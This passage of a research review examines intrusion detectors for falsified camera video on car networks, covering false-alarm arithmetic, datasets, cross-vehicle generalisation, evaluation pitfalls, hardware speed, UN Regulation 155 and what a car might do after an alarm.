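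## What would false alarms and unfamiliar vehicles do to these detectors on the road?

Most cars will never encounter an attacker, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose that 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and that somebody falsifies the camera data in one of them each day. Suppose also that the detector catches every attack and raises one false alarm per 50 hours of driving. (The numbers are invented, and the attack rate is probably far too high.) The fleet would have 2,000 false alarms a day and one real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 hours of driving, or one per 7.2 billion frames at 20 frames a second.

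Network security staff have dealt with false alarms for years. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper about alarm rules for computer networks, credits Axelsson with working out the arithmetic behind the problem. It also cites measurements from a real security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01 per cent, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Such a centre employs analysts to sort through the alerts, but a driver has only a few seconds to assess one while watching the road.

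### Several false alarms a second

Jeong and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for their 2021 detector of replayed video, but it can be calculated from their other figures. Their driving test contained 1,494,257 genuine packets and 376,236 injected ones. The most precise of their five networks found 99.49 per cent of the injected packets, or about 374,300. Its precision was 98.21 per cent, so 1.79 per cent of the packets it flagged, about 6,800, were genuine. This is a false-alarm rate of 0.46 per cent of all genuine packets. The same calculation gives 1.49 per cent for the least precise network.

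Packets arrived every 1,735 microseconds on average, or 576 times a second. Even though both false alarm rates are low, the networks would flag between 2.6 and 8.6 genuine packets every second.

A driver wouldn't experience each of these as a separate alarm, because the errors come in clusters. In one example from the paper, a single mistake led to five wrong classifications in a row. If every cluster were that long, the best network would still raise a false alarm about every two seconds. Some of the flagged packets probably came from the camera during an attack, when an alarm would be useful even if it pointed to the wrong packet. Jeong and colleagues don't separate these from the rest, but they warn of "false-alarm fatigue" in attack-free periods and suggest a different threshold to reduce it.

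X-SPUR, from 2026, has a false-alarm rate of the same order. It flagged 1.72 per cent of the genuine video windows in TOW-IDS, and Kim and Jeong traced 99 per cent of those to just two video streams. A fault in two streams may be easier to correct than one that affects them all, but in a car that carried one of those streams, the alarm would keep going off. The windows also overlap heavily, so the percentage doesn't translate directly into alarms per hour, the figure a manufacturer would need.

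The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Meyer, Häckel and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for the Systematic Assessment of Anomaly Detectors*, tested detectors on a simulated car network. They consider even one false alarm every 12 seconds "unacceptable" if it leads directly to a cockpit warning or a countermeasure. In one 12-second test, some packets from a simulated front camera arrived in the wrong order, and the better of two detectors missed 2 of 55 abnormal intervals and wrongly flagged 4 of 53 normal ones.

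### The recordings behind the scores

Three sets of recordings lie behind most of the results for video packets:

| Recordings | Where they come from | Amount | False video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay set, 2021 | A small test network with one USB camera, first in a laboratory and then in a moving vehicle | 70 minutes of normal video, plus versions with the attack | One old frame, sent repeatedly |
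| TOW-IDS | A test network for automotive Ethernet | About 7 million packets of normal traffic, plus two smaller captures | Injected video |
| CarDS, 2025 | A commercial electric car from 2020 | 258 recordings lasting 9 hours and 7 minutes, including attacks | A different stream in place of the rear-view camera's |

Hellemans and colleagues presented the CarDS dataset in December 2025 and wrote that no realistic recordings of automotive Ethernet had existed before. Their car has ten CAN buses and six Ethernet buses, so its traffic is much more varied than a test network's. But false camera video is a small part of the dataset. Kim and Jeong's test data from this car included 25 recordings of network scans, in which an attacker probes for open connections, and only five of replaced video.

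The public version of CarDS also differs slightly from the original traffic on the car's network. Hellemans and colleagues replaced the addresses and altered the attack data so that nobody could replay it to operate critical functions on production cars. This sensible precaution makes it a little less certain how a detector would respond to the original attacks.

Nine hours is far too short to measure the false-alarm rates that matter. If a detector raised no false alarms in nine hours of normal driving, one could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it raises fewer than one every three hours. Showing that the rate is below one in 50 hours would take about 150 hours of driving without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000. The imaginary fleet covers that in three days, so a large manufacturer could measure such a rate by running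 the detector without acting on its alarms, but a university with one test car could not.

Attack data is even harder to collect than normal traffic. *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (Sundfeldt, Widstam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the truck manufacturer Scania dealt with this for the CAN bus. Staging every kind of attack on a real truck would be dangerous and expensive, so the team wrote software that inserts artificial attacks into logs of normal traffic. Two neural networks trained on part of this data had false-alarm rates of 0.09 and 0.01 per cent on the rest, and missed 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of attacks. These are excellent results, but the same software generated the attacks for both training and testing. The team also points out that a generated log can't capture how the vehicle would have reacted.

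### From one vehicle to another

AERO had an AUC of 0.9969 on TOW-IDS, but when Kim and Jeong rebuilt and retrained it for the CarDS car, the best of four versions reached only 0.6239, not far above chance. At a threshold that flagged 0.5 per cent of normal traffic, it detected no more than 8 per cent of the network scans. X-SPUR, which they also retrained on the new car, reached an AUC of 0.9923.

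One explanation is that AERO's hand-picked inputs suit the three protocols in TOW-IDS, while the CarDS car uses different protocols. This explanation is incomplete, because two other language models that Kim and Jeong tested scored only 0.60 and 0.62, even though they, like X-SPUR, used text versions of the packets and no hand-picked features. The type of neural network evidently mattered too. A careless reconstruction of AERO seems unlikely, since Jeong was the original paper's lead author.

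The comparison tests whether a design works on a second car after retraining, but not whether a detector trained on one car would work on another without it, which would be harder. X-SPUR's surprisal values were about 40 times lower on CarDS than on TOW-IDS, so a raw-score threshold set on one network would be useless on the other. Calibration corrects for this, but it requires normal traffic from the new network. A manufacturer would therefore have to record normal traffic and calibrate the detector for each vehicle design, and possibly again after a software update that changes the traffic.

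The best-controlled evidence on differences between cars comes from the CAN bus. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, ran five detectors on seven public datasets, although not every detector could use every dataset. One dataset contains identical attacks on an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio. A detector that learns which message values normally occur together had an F1 of 30 per cent on the Astra and 89 per cent on the Clio. Because the attacks were the same, the difference most likely comes from the cars' normal traffic.

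Another detector, which learns the usual order of messages, had an F1 of 99.9 per cent on one dataset but only 30 per cent on the Astra and 23 per cent on the Clio. The detectors generally did well on the data their designers had used, and the ranking changed from one dataset to the next. Koltai and colleagues conclude that a result on one dataset doesn't reliably predict performance on another. They didn't test video streams, but the same caution applies to nearly all the camera detectors in the earlier sections, because their results come from only one or two vehicles or datasets.

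### How a test can flatter a detector

Some published scores are too high because of how the researchers divided their data. Jeong and colleagues first tested their 2021 detector on its indoor recordings, randomly assigning grids of 44 packets to training or testing. Neighbouring grids share 43 packets, which makes the test easier. Precision was 99.1 per cent in this test but 94.4 to 98.2 per cent in the moving car, where there was no such overlap. The scene and the packet rate also changed, so the drop may have more than one cause. Park and Kim's overlapping runs of packet lengths may also have made their test easier.

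The choice of threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. Kim and Jeong, for example, used labelled test data to help choose X-SPUR's threshold. Only 0.06 per cent of the normal windows used for calibration exceeded that threshold, compared with 0.81 per cent of normal windows in the test data, a rate more than 13 times as high. Smoothing may account for some of the increase, because it spreads high scores from an attack to nearby genuine windows. But a designer who relied only on the calibration data would have expected far fewer false alarms than the test produced, even though both datasets came from the same network.

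Kim and Jeong tuned the smoothing in a similar way. X-SPUR's AUC on TOW-IDS was 0.9901 when it averaged 7 windows, 0.9987 with 63 and 0.9924 with 127, and they chose 63. The number of windows changed the AUC by more than the difference between X-SPUR and AERO. They kept the same setting for CarDS without retuning it, which makes the result on that car more convincing.

Detectors of the same design can also perform differently by chance. X-SPUR's AUC ranged from 0.9880 to 0.9985 in the five repeated training runs. The five versions of the 2021 network had the same design and drew their training data from the same recordings, yet one flagged more than three times as many genuine packets as another. A manufacturer would install one trained network, so it would need to test that network rather than rely on the design's average.

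Koltai and colleagues show how misleading F1 can be. On one dataset, a detector had an F1 of 80 per cent, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its detection rate and the share of normal items it correctly left unflagged, was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. A detector that flags everything gets these scores if about two thirds of the test items are attacks. On another dataset, a second detector had an F1 of 98 per cent but a balanced accuracy of 57 per cent.

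TOW-IDS is less extreme, but X-SPUR's published figures imply that attacks make up about 27 per cent of the test windows. X-SPUR's precision on those windows was 97.9 per cent. If one window in a million contained an attack and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 0.012 per cent, or roughly one correct alarm in 8,000.

Published results can also contain simple mistakes. Koltai and colleagues planned to include a sixth detector, but found that the numbers of correctly flagged attacks and correctly accepted normal messages appeared to be swapped in its paper. This inflated the scores, and other researchers had already cited the paper widely. The team that wrote it confirmed the inconsistency.

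### Can a computer in the car keep up?

A detector has to work at least as fast as packets arrive, on hardware that a manufacturer is willing to install. Jeong and colleagues measured how long their network took to classify one packet. It took 83 microseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, 982 on a Jetson TX2 (a small computer with its own graphics processor), and 35,000 on a Raspberry Pi 3. A packet arrived every 1,735 microseconds, so the Jetson could keep up, but the Raspberry Pi was about 20 times too slow.

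Their camera's stream was slow for driver assistance. At 20 frames a second, the Kia's camera would send a packet about every 190 microseconds, and the simulated front camera in Meyer and colleagues' network sends one every 30 to 100 microseconds. The Jetson would be too slow to keep up with either. A smaller detection model would help, and da Luz and colleagues' version suggests that shrinking it need not reduce accuracy much.

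X-SPUR is much larger than AERO, with 98.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) compared with 289,000. On a Jetson AGX Orin, it processed about 228 windows a second, but TOW-IDS traffic produces about 1,973. Kim and Jeong therefore tried shortening the input and scoring only one window for every 12 packets. With these changes, the load fell to 164 windows a second, which was within the 299 the computer could process, and the AUC was still 0.9962. They don't report how the changes affected results for injected video, which was already the hardest attack for X-SPUR to detect. Their timings also exclude converting packets into text.

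X-SPUR's smoothing adds a separate delay because it needs later windows. The median wait was 466 milliseconds on TOW-IDS but 10.7 milliseconds on CarDS, where packets in a flow follow each other more closely. A fast camera stream would therefore shorten the wait but require more computing.

### What the regulation requires

Manufacturers can't leave out attack detection even if it is troublesome, because the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes it a condition for approving a vehicle type. The approval authority must check that the manufacturer has taken measures to detect and respond to attacks, and to log data that investigators could use afterwards. The manufacturer must also monitor continually for attacks, including on cars that customers already own, and be able to find signs of them in vehicle data and logs, while respecting the privacy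 rights of owners and drivers.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity* quotes a further paragraph, on the vehicle itself, that requires measures to detect and prevent attacks on vehicles of that type, support the manufacturer's monitoring and allow later analysis.

These paragraphs set no limit on false alarms and don't specify which links need a detector or what the car should do after an alarm. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the British approval body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the regulation as audit-based, with assessors examining management systems and interviewing staff. The regulation also calls for tests on a vehicle, focused on the highest risks. Sundfeldt and colleagues say it mandates an in-vehicle intrusion detector, among other measures. The paragraphs on detection are less specific, and a manufacturer could presumably argue for other ways of meeting them.

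Logging is the response the regulation describes most clearly, and it is also the one where false alarms do the least harm, because a mistaken log entry doesn't frighten the driver or change the car's speed. But someone has to read the logs, and 2,000 false entries a day would put the manufacturer's analysts in much the same position as those in the security operations centre.

### What should the car do after an alarm?

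A log doesn't protect the car that is under attack. For that, the car must do something within seconds, such as warning the driver, handing over control, ignoring the camera or stopping. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, provide some of the few figures on how well such responses work. (They are a different team from the one that compared two interpretations of the same image.)

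They ran OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in a simulator. The car approached slower traffic at 50 miles an hour while the researchers falsified the program's estimate of the distance to the car in front, the curve it should steer, or both. The errors matched those that printed patches had caused in earlier experiments. Without any safety measure, every run ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each response prevented:

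| Response | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone, with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Automatic braking that uses the falsified data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Automatic braking with its own independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, independent braking and limits on the program's commands | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| A neural network that takes over, using accurate sensor data | 33% | 40% | 23% |

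The first column strongly supports adding a second source of data. Automatic braking prevented every accident when it had its own sensor, but fewer than a fifth of them when it used the same false distance as the rest of the system. An alarm about the camera is much more useful if the car has other data to rely on.

Adding safety systems sometimes made the car less safe. When both values were false, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, but adding automatic braking and command limits reduced this to 52 per cent. Chen and colleagues explain that braking took priority over the driver, who dealt better with the steering. The neural network in the last row did badly even though it had accurate data. When the distance was false, it cut forward collisions from 82.5 to 1.7 per cent of runs, but the share in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 17.5 to 65.8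 per cent.

These figures come entirely from simulation. The simulated driver follows fixed rules and reacts to events such as a collision warning or an unsafe distance, not to a detector's alarm. Chen and colleagues didn't test any of the responses after a false alarm, when the car's response would itself be the only problem.

Warning the driver is the mildest response after logging, but the driver needs time to react. Chen and colleagues found that drivers who reacted within one second prevented 78 per cent of the accidents that a false curve would have caused, compared with 40 per cent for those who took 3.5 seconds. Peri and Wool's thief can stop the car in as little as 2.58 seconds. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react would need the warning within a frame or two of the start of the attack. If the stop took 5.25 seconds, the detector would have 2.75 seconds, or 55 frames, which is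 much more realistic. A warning also loses its value if most of the earlier ones were false.

Ignoring the camera makes sense only if the car can drive without it. *REACT* (2024) describes software that chooses a vehicle's response to an intrusion and first checks that the response is possible, since a backup sensor may not exist. Cars usually have no backup sensor for reading road signs and traffic lights. The detector then checks whether the response helped, and the software can try another if it didn't. This process needs a clear stopping rule, or it could repeat endlessly.

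A car could also try to repair the picture, but a bad repair can be worse than none. In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) tested repairs on images with paint-like or mud-like obstructions, which are easier to notice than a forged sign. Recognition software found 59 per cent of the objects in the obstructed images, but only 30 per cent after an automatic repair. A check that rejected bad repairs raised this to 61 per cent, but it had to compare each repair with a clean copy of the same image, which a car on the road wouldn't have. When a repair isn't trustworthy, they recommend falling back on other sensors, driving in a restricted mode or stopping safely.

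Stopping when the traffic behind doesn't expect it is risky too. In a test without any attack, OpenPilot slowed the car from 21.7 to 9.6 metres a second in 4.7 seconds as it approached another vehicle, and Chen and colleagues warn that such abrupt braking could cause rear-end collisions in congested traffic. Handing control to the driver needlessly is also hazardous if the driver isn't ready. If the imaginary fleet's cars stopped at every alarm, they would make 2,000 unnecessary stops a day to respond to one attack.

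An attacker could set off an alarm on purpose. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, consider someone who alters harmless CAN messages so that a detector flags them, which could trigger unnecessary countermeasures and make people stop trusting the detector. The detectors they tested mostly resisted this. On a camera link, setting off an alarm might take no skill, because a crude forgery is enough. If the car responds by pulling over and stopping, Peri and Wool's thief could stop it without a convincing stop sign.
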